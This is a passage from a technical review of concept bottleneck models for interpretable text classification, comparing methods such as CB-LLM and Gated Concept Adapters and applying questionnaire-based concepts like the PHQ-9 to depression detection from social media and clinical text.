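The invented restaurant model gave a 0.73 chance of a good rating to the reviewer who loved the room but was furious about the bill. If the true rating is bad, the loss is −log(0.27) = 1.31, compared with 0.31 if it is good. Several badly rated reviews like this would be at the top of the high-loss list, and a language model given them together would probably propose "price" as a concept. But mislabelled and sarcastic reviews also have high losses, so some proposed concepts will reflect noise.

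Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, using only about 250 texts from each because every text needs several GPT-4 queries. Even if all 250 were used for testing, an accuracy near 85% would have a standard error of more than 2 points, so tests of this size cannot detect a small difference in accuracy from a black-box model.

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents C³M, a method that starts with concepts people have already labelled. ChatGPT adds more concepts and labels the texts for them. The concept predictor is an older language model, GPT-2 or BERT, so new texts need no calls to ChatGPT. Builders can also check the concept predictor against the human labels. However, the method needs a dataset with concept labels, and the one Tan and colleagues used has roughly 28,000 texts.

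Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use neither human labels nor large language models. A small language model labels the texts, and to build a complete list of concepts, the method keeps adding ones that are both important for the answer and identifiable in the text. They report better completeness and more accurate concept detection than competing methods. For tasks with few labelled texts, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, skip the trained concept predictor and classify each text directly by its similarity to the concepts.

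*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) describes a more recent loop. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes/no features and answers them for each text, and a logistic regression predicts the class from the answers. Haiku then receives data on which classes the regression confuses, how often each feature is "yes" in each class, and how much accuracy drops without each feature. It writes a revised list, which replaces the old one only if it scores better in cross-validation. On a dataset of emotional comments, for example, Haiku dropped "presence of exclamation marks", which was "yes" for several emotions, and added a feature about threats and aggressive action to identify anger.

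The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The word-based model is a logistic regression on word frequencies. In the last column, Haiku names the class directly, with no features and no training.

| Task | Word-based model | First feature list | Evolved list | Haiku alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Seven emotions (GoEmotions) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
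| Credit risk (HELOC) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Each figure averages three test splits of only 100 cases each, and a single split has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points. The 8-point deficit on news and the 18-point lead on credit risk are large enough to take seriously, but the 2-point lead on emotions is not.

The credit result is also weak evidence about good black-box models. Haiku alone classed 81% of the applicants as at risk, although only half were. Butler and colleagues made the text from a table of credit records, and the evolved features are thresholds on the table's columns, such as fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. Decision trees find thresholds like these without a language model, but the study includes no random forest or boosted trees.

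### One review from input to answer

CB-LLM, from Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, handles much larger datasets because no language model has to read the training texts to score them. It has five steps:

1. ChatGPT writes a separate list of concepts for each class. The two lists for Yelp reviews contain 248 concepts in total, such as "Overpriced" and "Generous portion sizes".
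2. An embedding model turns every concept and every training text into a vector. The score of concept j for text x is the dot product of their vectors, S_j(x) = E(c_j) · E(x), which is high when the two are similar in meaning.
3. A step called automatic concept correction changes some of the scores.
4. A pretrained language network learns to reproduce the corrected scores in a new layer with one unit per concept.
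5. The program sets negative unit values to zero and fits a linear layer that predicts the class, with a penalty that removes most of the weights.

A new text passes only through the trained network and the linear layer. One Yelp review describes a taco shop with a cool, clean atmosphere and very bland meat, and the writer probably won't return. Sun and colleagues list the three most active concepts for this review, which are the first three in the table below. The fourth row and all the values and weights are invented. A positive weight favours a good rating.

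| Concept | Unit value | Value passed on | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unappetizing food | 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Clean and inviting ambiance | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Quiet and relaxing atmosphere | 0.3 | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Generous portion sizes | −0.2 | 0 | +1.2 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.6, so the chance of a good rating is 1/(1 + e^0.6) = 0.35, and the model predicts a bad one. If a user switches off "Unappetizing food", the score rises to +1.2 and the chance to 0.77. The real model's prediction changed in the same direction when Sun and colleagues switched that concept off.

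Switching it off for the whole test set changed 370 predictions from bad to good. A separate language model classified 313 of those reviews (85%) as clearly containing the concept. Switching off "Overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions, and 2,162 of those reviews (79%) clearly complained about prices. The "Overpriced" unit also affected the predictions for the other 21%, which had no clear complaint about prices.

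### What the correction step changes

The correction in step 3 uses the class label, which is the answer the model is supposed to predict:

corrected score = S_j(x) if S_j(x) > 0 and ChatGPT wrote concept j for the class of x, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the taco review were a training case. The similarity scores below are invented. The last two columns give the values the network would learn to reproduce, depending on the review's rating.

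| Concept | Written for | Similarity | Target if rated bad | Target if rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unappetizing food | bad reviews | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Clean and inviting ambiance | good reviews | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Quiet and relaxing atmosphere | good reviews | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Generous portion sizes | good reviews | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The text is identical in both cases, but the targets share only one zero. If the rating is bad, training penalises the network for activating the clean atmosphere concept, even though the reviewer describes a clean atmosphere. To reproduce the targets, the network has to predict the rating first and then activate only the concepts on that class's list. Anyone could identify the class from the corrected targets by checking which list has non-zero values, so the accuracy ceiling is close to 100% whatever the concepts are. The bird models had a similar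 problem when every photograph of a species received the same labels.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The black box is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task. Sun and colleagues also built their own version of TBM and C³M, in which Llama 3, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, labels the concepts for 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Llama-labelled concepts | CB-LLM, uncorrected | CB-LLM, corrected | Black box |
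|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 92.7 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.7 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.4 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Sun and colleagues describe the uncorrected gap as 1 to 5%, and they take the corrected results as a sign that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The test accuracy is sound because the correction uses only training labels. But the corrected model isn't good evidence against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because its training favors concept values that match the answer even where they contradict the text.

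The uncorrected model is a better measure of the accuracy lost by using the named concepts. Because the datasets are easy, a gap of 1 to 5 points means that it makes about twice as many mistakes as the black box on three datasets and three times as many on Yelp.

Some corrections probably fix real errors. An embedding can place "bland food" close to a review that praises the food, only because both are about food, and the class label would remove that false match. But mismatches remain after the correction. One of the texts that most strongly activates "Clever and unexpected humor" reads like a complaint about a comedy that relies on knees in the crotch.

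Online workers gave the corrected concepts an average of 4.12 out of 5 for how well they matched the texts that activated them most, against 2.75 for the Llama-labelled version. These ratings don't measure the errors that the correction introduces, because the workers saw only texts where a concept was strongly active. They would not have seen a bad review that praises the atmosphere but gets a zero for that concept. A better check would be to have people label a few hundred texts that contain a concept from the other class's list, such as good reviews that complain about prices, and measure concept accuracy on those alone.

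Sun and colleagues write that the uncorrected model significantly outperforms the Llama-labelled one, but the uncorrected model trails on three of the four datasets with RoBERTa and leads on all four only with GPT-2. On Yelp, the Llama-labelled model did better with 1,000 labelled texts than the model using similarity scores did with 560,000, which suggests that a small set of good concept labels can be more useful than a large set of poor ones.

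With Gemma 2, the corrected model beat its black box on Yelp by 2.3 points. But that black box scored 96.3%, less than the older and smaller RoBERTa, so it was probably poorly tuned.

### Concepts that restate the label

In the extreme case, a concept such as "the review is positive" restates the label, so the concept predictor does the whole classification and the label predictor copies the result.

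A simple check is to measure how well each concept predicts the answer by itself. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are good and half are bad, and "the food is bland" holds for 45% of the bad reviews and 4% of the good ones. Predicting a bad rating when the concept holds and a good one otherwise is right in (45 + 96)/2 = 70.5% of cases, so the model needs other evidence too. If "the review is positive" holds for 97% of the good reviews and 3% of the bad ones, it predicts the rating correctly 97% of the time, and the other concepts hardly matter.

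Asking a language model for concepts class by class encourages this kind of repetition. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, retrained CB-LLM on news topics and measured how closely each concept was tied to a single class. CB-LLM scored 0.82, while their own models, whose concepts have no names during training, scored 0.39 and 0.51. For a version of CB-LLM that generates text, Sun and colleagues used the class labels as the concepts, so the concepts for news were world, sport, business and technology.

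The evolved features of Butler and colleagues also include some near-copies of the class labels. For news, where one of the four classes is Sports, the feature with the largest weight is whether the text contains sports terminology, such as the names of athletes or leagues. A person can at least check this feature by pointing to the words, whereas with "the article is about sport" they could check only the verdict. Another useful test is to give the concept to labellers who don't know the task. If they need to decide the class before they can answer, the concept is too close to the class.

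Deleting a suspect concept and refitting the model shows how much the model's accuracy depended on it. Accuracy may fall only slightly if another concept also restates the label, so near-copies should be deleted together.

### Adjectives for hate speech, with tree models included

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives as concepts to recognise hate speech and counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose it. Social scientists chose the adjectives, which include "derogatory", "defamatory" and "prejudiced". A program asks Llama 3.1 whether each adjective describes each text. The label predictor multiplies each adjective's score by a learned number between 0 and 1, then passes the results to a small neural network.

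This is one of the few text studies that include tree models. The table gives macro F1. "Words" means the model received word frequencies, and "adjectives" means it received Llama's scores. The black box is XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Task | Random forest, words | Boosted trees, words | Random forest, adjectives | Boosted trees, adjectives | Logistic regression, adjectives | Concept model | Black box |
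|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive German posts | 0.535 | 0.571 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| Open or covert trolling | 0.531 | 0.547 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| Hate, counter-speech or neutral | 0.323 | 0.374 | 0.487 | 0.562 | 0.577 | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| Seven types of counter-speech | 0.259 | 0.368 | 0.486 | 0.534 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| Counter-speech on YouTube | 0.689 | 0.668 | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.739 | 0.781 |

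The concept model beats the word-based random forest by 5 to 37 points, whereas the forest won in Lage and Doshi-Velez's study, where both models started from word counts. Here a language model predicts the concepts using knowledge from its own training, while the forest has to learn what words mean from a few thousand posts. Anyone who compares such a concept model only with a forest on word counts will therefore almost always see the concept model win.

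Giving the forest the adjective scores raises its result by 3 to 23 points, but logistic regression on the same scores does at least as well as both tree models on every task. Logistic regression trails the full concept model by 1.5 points on average. On these datasets, a builder could replace the small neural network with logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly, and lose little performance.

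On average, the concept model scores 0.685 and the black box 0.713. Most of that gap comes from the task with seven types of counter-speech, such as facts, humour and questions. Adjectives describe tone, so the model probably can't use them to tell a question from a statement of fact. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also gave the label predictor the text's own embedding, the result on this task rose to 0.714 and the average to 0.696, but the predictions no longer depended on the adjectives alone.

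Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also report that their model beats the best published scores on four of the five datasets, but their own black box beats it on three. GPT-4o with five worked examples in its prompt did better still on the German posts (0.854) and the seven types of counter-speech (0.763), though they suspect that GPT-4o had seen the German posts in training.

Their method has an optional penalty that also uses the class labels, to discourage an adjective from being strong in more than one class. The penalty lowered macro F1 by about a point. Unlike the correction in CB-LLM, it changes only how much the label predictor uses each adjective, not Llama's scores. A derogatory post therefore keeps its score for "derogatory" even if its label is counter-speech.

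### Fifty questions about a clinical note

ClinStructor uses a patient's admission notes to predict whether the patient will die in intensive care. A language model reads 1,000 notes and proposes 20 questions for each, such as "What is the patient's age?". A program groups the 20,000 proposals by shared wording or topic name, adds up the importance ratings the language model gave them, and keeps the top 50. The language model then answers these questions for every note, with "N/A" where the note doesn't contain the answer. A smaller language model learns to predict the outcome from the answers alone.

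K and colleagues trained their models on 7,078 notes and tested them on 2,050, with equal numbers of patients who died and survived. With Qwen models, the best concept-based AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.882 for a network given the full notes. With Llama models, it was 0.860, compared with 0.889. The smallest networks lost more, about 4 points.

The answers are free text, and the answer to "What are the patient's physical exam findings?" can copy a whole paragraph of the note, so the modest loss doesn't show that 50 readable concepts capture nearly everything in it. The final predictor is a fine-tuned language model, so a doctor can see what information it received but not how it used it. K and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the answers to numbers or categories, which would allow a simpler predictor but probably lower the accuracy.

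The fixed questions let hospital staff control the input by deleting a question about a protected characteristic, or one whose answer reveals the outcome. But if they delete the question about ethnicity, other free-text answers could still mention it.

Fewer questions sometimes worked nearly as well. The Llama version scored 0.849 with the top ten questions and 0.854 with all 50. The Qwen version scored 0.741 with ten questions, 0.849 with 20 and 0.869 with all 50. Between 40% and 50% of all answers were "N/A", so a prediction typically used 25 to 30 real answers.

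### Concepts named after training

Ranjbar and colleagues train Gated Concept Adapters before naming the concepts. They attach small modules to several layers of a pretrained network. Each module turns every word or word fragment into a set of values, scales each value by a gate between 0 and 1, and averages the scaled values over the text, giving more weight to some words than others. The label predictor receives only these averages. To name each value, two language models propose names based on the phrases that activate it most, and a third chooses between them.

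The table compares the adapters with a fine-tuned network of the same type. In the two-step version, the researchers fine-tuned the network in the ordinary way, froze it, and then trained the adapters.

| Task and measure | Black box | Adapters | Two-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions (GoEmotions), macro F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.509 |
| Toxic comments, F1 | 0.716 | 0.708 | not reported |
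| News topics (AG News), accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

The loss on emotions is mostly on the rare ones. Ranjbar and colleagues also trained a version without the penalties that encourage distinct, selective concepts. It scored 0.451, so the penalties don't explain the loss. The bottleneck between the network and the answer probably causes it. The two-step version recovers most of the loss, but it takes its values from a network already trained to recognise the emotions.

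Setting the ten most influential values to zero lowered the predicted chance of the correct emotions by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten random values. This shows that the predictions depend on these values, but not that the values' names describe them accurately. For toxic comments, the researchers also trained a small set of multipliers on the finished model's values. The multipliers nearly halved the change in the toxicity score when one identity group replaced another in a comment, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

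Three of the studies use AG News, so their results can go side by side.

| Model | What sets the concept values | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved features | Haiku's yes/no answers | 81.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' version of TBM and C³M | Llama's yes/no answers | 89.7 |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected | Similarity between text and concept | 90.1 |
| CB-LLM, corrected | Similarity and the class label | 94.5 |
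| Gated Concept Adapters | Training on the task, with names added later | 94.4–95.1 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | No concepts | 94.8–95.1 |

The models match the black box in accuracy only where a concept's value depends little on its name. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since the evolved features had only 400 training texts and the Llama-labelled version had 1,000. A fair test would train all of these models on the same texts and check a sample of each model's concept values against human labels.

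### The cost of scoring a text

Some systems need a large language model for every new text, and others need it only while the builder is preparing the training data.

| System | Large-model work for each new text |
|---|---|
| TBM | Several queries |
| Adjective model | One query per adjective |
| Evolved features | One query for all ten features |
| ClinStructor | One set of 50 answers, then a smaller language model |
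| C³M, CB-LLM and Gated Concept Adapters | None |

Separate queries are slow. In timings from Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 encyclopedia entries for 476 concepts, or about 32 seconds per entry. At that rate, labeling the full training set of 560,000 entries would have taken around 200 days. The embedding model scored all of them in 1.7 hours, or 0.01 seconds each.

Butler and colleagues put all the questions in one prompt, so each text needs only one query. Their loop also needs about 5,000 queries during training, for ten rounds with 500 texts. In a combined prompt, the model's answer to one question may affect the next, especially if it has already inferred a likely class. A builder can test for this by asking some of the questions separately and comparing the answers.

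Shortening the list of concepts saves money only if each concept has its own query. With 30 concepts and 10,000 texts a month, scoring each concept separately takes 300,000 queries, while scoring all the concepts for a text in one prompt takes 10,000.

### Scores that change between runs

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question about the same text can get different answers. Suppose a model answers yes to "Does the writer sound hostile?" with probability 0.6. Two runs will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers barely helps, because two such majorities still disagree 46% of the time. If the concept has a weight of 2 in a logistic regression, each change between yes and no multiplies or divides the classifier's predicted odds by e², about 7.4.

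Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities that the model's answer starts with "Yes", "yes", "YES" or a similar variant. If those probabilities are 0.45, 0.13 and 0.02, the concept score is 0.60 in every run. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which is one reason they chose an open-weight model. Using probabilities also makes the concepts soft, which allows leakage.

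Results varied widely between runs when language models classified the posts directly. On the German posts, o3-mini's macro F1 averaged 0.666 with a standard deviation of 0.165 over five runs, even though each prediction was the majority vote of three answers.

Stable scores can still change when someone replaces the language model. On the trolling data, logistic regression reached 0.671 with adjective scores from Llama 3.1 but only 0.356 with scores from Llama 2, even though the researchers fitted it separately to each. A label predictor that keeps its old weights after the language model changes could do even worse. Builders should therefore record the exact model version and prompt, and keep a few hundred scored texts as a reference. After changing the model or prompt, they can rescore those texts, compare the scores for each concept, and refit the label predictor if the scores have changed.

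## Depression questionnaires and survey answers

Clinicians have already written a concept list for depression, so a builder doesn't need a language model to generate one. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) covers nine symptoms: loss of interest or pleasure (anhedonia), low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite changes, feelings of worthlessness, trouble concentrating, unusually slow or restless movement, and thoughts of suicide or self-harm. People rate how often each symptom bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* traces the items to the DSM-IV, an edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers often count a total of 10 or more as depression, as in *Identifying depression in the United States veterans using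 deep learning algorithms*. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) has 21 items, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 63.

A validated depression questionnaire supplies named concepts, a definition of each, and a label predictor, which adds up the scores and applies a cut-off. But it is meant for respondents who answer every question about themselves. Someone who writes "I can't sleep" online hasn't said on how many days this happened, and a missing mention of sleep can't be treated as an answer of 0.

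Whether the list of concepts is complete depends on the label the model has to predict. The nine items exactly determine the label "PHQ-9 total of at least 10", but they may leave out something that matters for a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

### Nine symptoms in Reddit posts

*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept bottleneck model built on the PHQ-9, although the paper doesn't call it one. The model takes a Reddit user's first 400 posts and predicts whether the user is depressed.

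Nobody had labelled posts for the nine symptoms, so the researchers wrote search patterns such as "can't sleep" and ran them over posts from 127 mental-health forums and a more general collection. Matching posts became positive examples, unless they were cheerful, hypothetical, negated or about someone else. The negative examples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, and positive posts with "I" changed to "she".

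They then trained the model sequentially, using soft concepts. They first trained nine separate symptom classifiers on top of BERT and froze them, so later training could not change what the symptom scores meant. A second network takes the nine scores for each post in chronological order and uses patterns across neighbouring posts to predict depression.

Nguyen and colleagues compared six versions. One feeds the phrase matches into a neural network, and the other five are:

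- **Phrase counts:** the model counts pattern matches and applies a threshold.
- **Symptom scores:** the second network receives nine numbers per post.
- **Symptom vectors:** it receives the hidden layer of each symptom classifier, which holds much more information than a score and has no readable meaning.
- **Scores plus a free unit:** a tenth value, with no assigned symptom, learns whatever helps to predict depression.
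- **BERT:** the second network receives BERT's output directly, with no symptoms.

All three datasets come from Reddit, but their creators chose the users differently. RSDD has about 9,000 people who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 controls, and excludes posts from mental-health forums. eRisk also relies on reported diagnoses but keeps posts from those forums, and has only 214 depressed users and 1,493 controls. TRT compares 6,805 members of a depression forum with 57,155 users of a general question forum. The table gives F1 for the depressed class.

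| Trained on | Tested on | Phrase counts | Symptom scores | Symptom vectors | Scores plus free unit | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
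| RSDD | eRisk | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

When training and test users come from the same dataset, the models based on symptom scores are 18 points behind BERT on TRT, 6 on RSDD and 17 on eRisk. Nguyen and colleagues call these constrained models competitive, which is reasonable for RSDD but overstates the results on TRT and eRisk.

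When the test users come from a dataset the model wasn't trained on, the order often reverses. With TRT as the training set, the symptom scores beat BERT by 13 points on RSDD and 26 on eRisk. A likely reason is that members of a depression forum and users of a general question forum differ in topic and style as well as in mood. BERT can use all of these differences, but many of them disappear in the other datasets. For one depressed eRisk user, the TRT-trained symptom model relied most on posts about low self-esteem and wanting life to end, while one of BERT's top two posts was about being scared of life after college.

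The transfer advantage depends largely on TRT. Across all six transfers, the symptom scores averaged 0.43 and BERT averaged 0.36. Without the two transfers that start from TRT, the averages were 0.46 and 0.44. BERT was a point ahead in both transfers from RSDD, and on eRisk it also had a higher AUC, 0.84 against 0.80. So the bottleneck helped a great deal when the training data contained a strong misleading clue and made little difference otherwise. The image experiment with swapped bird backgrounds worked the same way, but there the researchers had planted the clue.

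#### A cut-off that doesn't transfer

The most dramatic result in the table, BERT's 0.15 on eRisk, exaggerates how much BERT had lost. Its AUC there was 0.84, against 0.85 for the symptom scores, so it ranked depressed users above controls almost as well. F1 also depends on the cut-off above which the model flags someone. About 12.5% of eRisk users are depressed, and flagging everybody would give an F1 of

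2 × 0.125 / (1 + 0.125) = 0.22

if the test set has the same mix. A model that ranks people well but scores below 0.22 must be flagging too few of them. Choosing a new cut-off on a small labelled sample from eRisk would probably have recovered much of the loss. That wouldn't have been enough on RSDD, where BERT's AUC was only 0.66, against 0.78 for the symptom scores. Anyone who tests a model on a new dataset should report AUC along with F1, since a bad cut-off is much cheaper to fix than a bad ranking.

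#### The free tenth unit

BERT never saw the pattern-matched symptom posts, so some of the transfer advantage could come from this extra training data and not from the bottleneck. The version with the free unit helps separate the two explanations because it has the same nine symptom classifiers. Adding the unit raised F1 by 8 to 19 points within a dataset, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.21, about BERT's level, in the transfer from TRT to RSDD. In that transfer, the restriction to nine symptoms mattered more than the extra data. But in the two transfers from RSDD, the free unit raised F1 by 3 and 6 points. Whether this side channel helps on new data therefore depends on what it learns from the training data.

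### How accurate the symptom scores are

Three annotators labelled 900 posts so that Nguyen and colleagues could test the symptom classifiers. In the table, agreement is Cohen's kappa between annotators. The last column shows how much the depression F1 fell on average when the researchers removed that symptom from the model. The column for always answering "yes" is calculated from the number of positive and negative posts in each test sample.

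| Symptom | Classifier's F1 | F1 of always "yes" | Annotators' agreement | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Fatigue | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Mood | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Sleep | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Slow or restless movement | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Self-esteem | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
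| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Eating | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Nguyen and colleagues say that the nine classifiers perform well overall, but if the reported scores are F1 scores for the positive class, as the study's depression scores are, three classifiers do clearly worse than always answering "yes" and a fourth does no better. Always answering "yes" scores unusually well here because the test samples contain a much higher share of positive posts than ordinary Reddit does. Even so, an F1 of 0.54 for anhedonia means the classifier misses many real cases, raises many false alarms, or both.

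Anhedonia and fatigue are among the three symptoms that contribute most to the depression prediction, and they have the two lowest F1 scores. A clinician checking the evidence for a prediction would therefore find mistakes in some of the symptoms that influence it most. One typical mistake was treating "I completely lost my interest in him" as anhedonia.

The classifiers recognise more than the phrases they learned from. When the researchers trained them on half of the patterns for a symptom and tested them on posts that matched the other half, F1 was between 0.66 and 0.86. For anhedonia it was about 0.8, far above the 0.54 against human labels, so the classifier predicted the patterns better than the symptom itself. A builder who uses pattern-matched labels needs a human-labelled sample to detect this gap.

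### Language models that complete the questionnaire

In *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to fill in a depression questionnaire, the BDI-II, from a person's social media posts. For each of an item's four answer options, an embedding model retrieves the person's most similar posts. The language model then reads these posts and scores the item from 0 to 3. The label predictor is the questionnaire's own scoring rule, which adds up the item scores, so neither stage needs training on depression data.

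Two small datasets contain real BDI-II answers from 20 and 70 Reddit users. The best systems chose exactly the right option for about 42% of items, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the smaller dataset, the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 was off by an average of 0.786 points per item and 9.1 points on the total, according to the benchmark's closeness scores. The total would have been off by 21 × 0.786 = 16.5 points if all the item errors had gone in the same direction. Because some errors cancelled out, a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual symptom scores are right.

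Ravenda and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o-mini detects depression better when it completes a questionnaire than when it is asked directly whether a user is depressed. They removed explicit mentions of a depression diagnosis from posts by 52 depressed users and 349 controls, then gave the model the posts with different instructions.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
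| Decide whether the user is depressed | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Complete the depression part of the DASS-42 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Complete the BDI-II | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Complete the PHQ-9 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Combine all three questionnaires | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Here the bottleneck did better than the unrestricted version of the same model. With only 52 depressed users, a recall of 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the ranking of the individual questionnaires is uncertain. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on such users, the black box a builder would want to beat. In a similar test on self-harm, a fine-tuned BERT model generally did better than the questionnaire method.

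Missing evidence is a recurring problem. Ravenda and colleagues note that their method sometimes finds too little in the posts to support a diagnosis. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) found the same problem with a different form, the 24-item Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. They had o3-mini rate every item from interview transcripts of people at high risk of schizophrenia. When the interviewer had asked about symptoms systematically, the average predicted total was 36, close to the true 38. With open conversations it was 28, because the model tended to give low ratings to symptoms that nobody had brought up.

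The usual measure of agreement, the share of ratings within one point of the clinician's, did not show this difference. Chen and colleagues report a median share across items of 0.84 for the systematic interviews and 0.88 for the open ones. Ratings start at 1, and an average total of 38 over 24 items means an average rating of 1.6, so a model that gives low ratings to everything will often be within a point. The correlation between predicted and true totals showed the difference better, at 0.58 for the systematic interviews and 0.39 for the open ones. For patients with an earlier assessment, repeating the previous total was more accurate than having the model read only the new transcript. Giving the model the earlier transcript and score as well produced the best result.

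Some systems use the PHQ-9 but don't predict its nine items as an intermediate step. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models on 3,699 people's spoken accounts of happy and distressing memories. The model assigns a probability to each possible PHQ-9 total from 0 to 27, and the probabilities above the cut-off are added to give the chance of depression. Its best version reached an AUC of 0.846 at a cut-off of 10. But the model produces no symptom scores that a person could check or correct, and the explanation it writes alongside the prediction doesn't determine the prediction.

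Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *EDA*, sort passages from video transcripts by PHQ-9 symptom and record whether each passage describes a symptom that is current, past, denied or someone else's. This helps with finding evidence, but they don't score the items. A language model makes the text judgement after reading both the passages and the original transcript, so the prediction can depend on more than the symptoms. A builder who wants corrections to change the answer predictably needs item scores and a fixed rule, as in Ravenda and colleagues' system.

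### A questionnaire total is already a bottleneck

With survey data, the nine answers are the input, so there is no need to extract them from text. There seem to be no published studies that train a concept bottleneck model on survey answers. The closest in name is *Extracting relevant structures from self-determination theory questionnaires via Information Bottleneck method* (Barbato and De Groote, 2018), which groups questionnaire items into clusters that preserve as much relevant information as possible. It uses the clusters to explore a motivation questionnaire, not to predict an outcome.

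Psychologists have nevertheless used bottlenecks on survey data for decades, because scoring a questionnaire is one. The concept predictor g adds up the answers with equal weights and never changes, and whatever model comes next sees only the total. These two invented people have the same PHQ-9 score:

| Symptom | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 3 | 0 |
| Low mood | 3 | 1 |
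| Poor sleep | 1 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 1 | 3 |
| Appetite changes | 0 | 2 |
| Feelings of worthlessness | 2 | 0 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 2 |
| Slow or restless movement | 0 | 1 |
| Thoughts of self-harm | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Loss of interest and low mood are the two cardinal symptoms of major depression. Person A has both nearly every day, while Person B, who also scores 12, might be a new parent or a shift worker. A model that receives only the total, even a random forest, must give them the same prediction. The form can be filled in 4^9 = 262,144 ways but has only 28 possible totals, and 27,876 of those ways add up to 12.

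A model that receives all nine answers can tell the two people apart. A model could instead receive a few part scores, such as one for mood and thinking and one for sleep, energy and appetite. This would be a wider bottleneck than the total, with values that people can still read. The accuracy lost by using only the total can be measured, and several studies have compared totals with individual answers.

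### Totals against single items

In *Optimizing the predictive power of depression screenings using machine learning*, Terhorst, Sander and colleagues (2023) predicted whether a structured clinical interview would find a major depressive episode. They had 1,030 assessments from two treatment trials, and they used three questionnaires: the PHQ-9, which patients fill in, and the QIDS-16 and HAM-D-17, which clinicians rate. For each questionnaire, they tried 261 combinations of models and settings, including random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks, and tested the one that did best in training.

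| Questionnaire | Best model using the items | AUC, items | AUC, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIDS-16 | Logistic regression | 0.935 | 0.900 |
| HAM-D-17 | Random forest | 0.876 | 0.873 |
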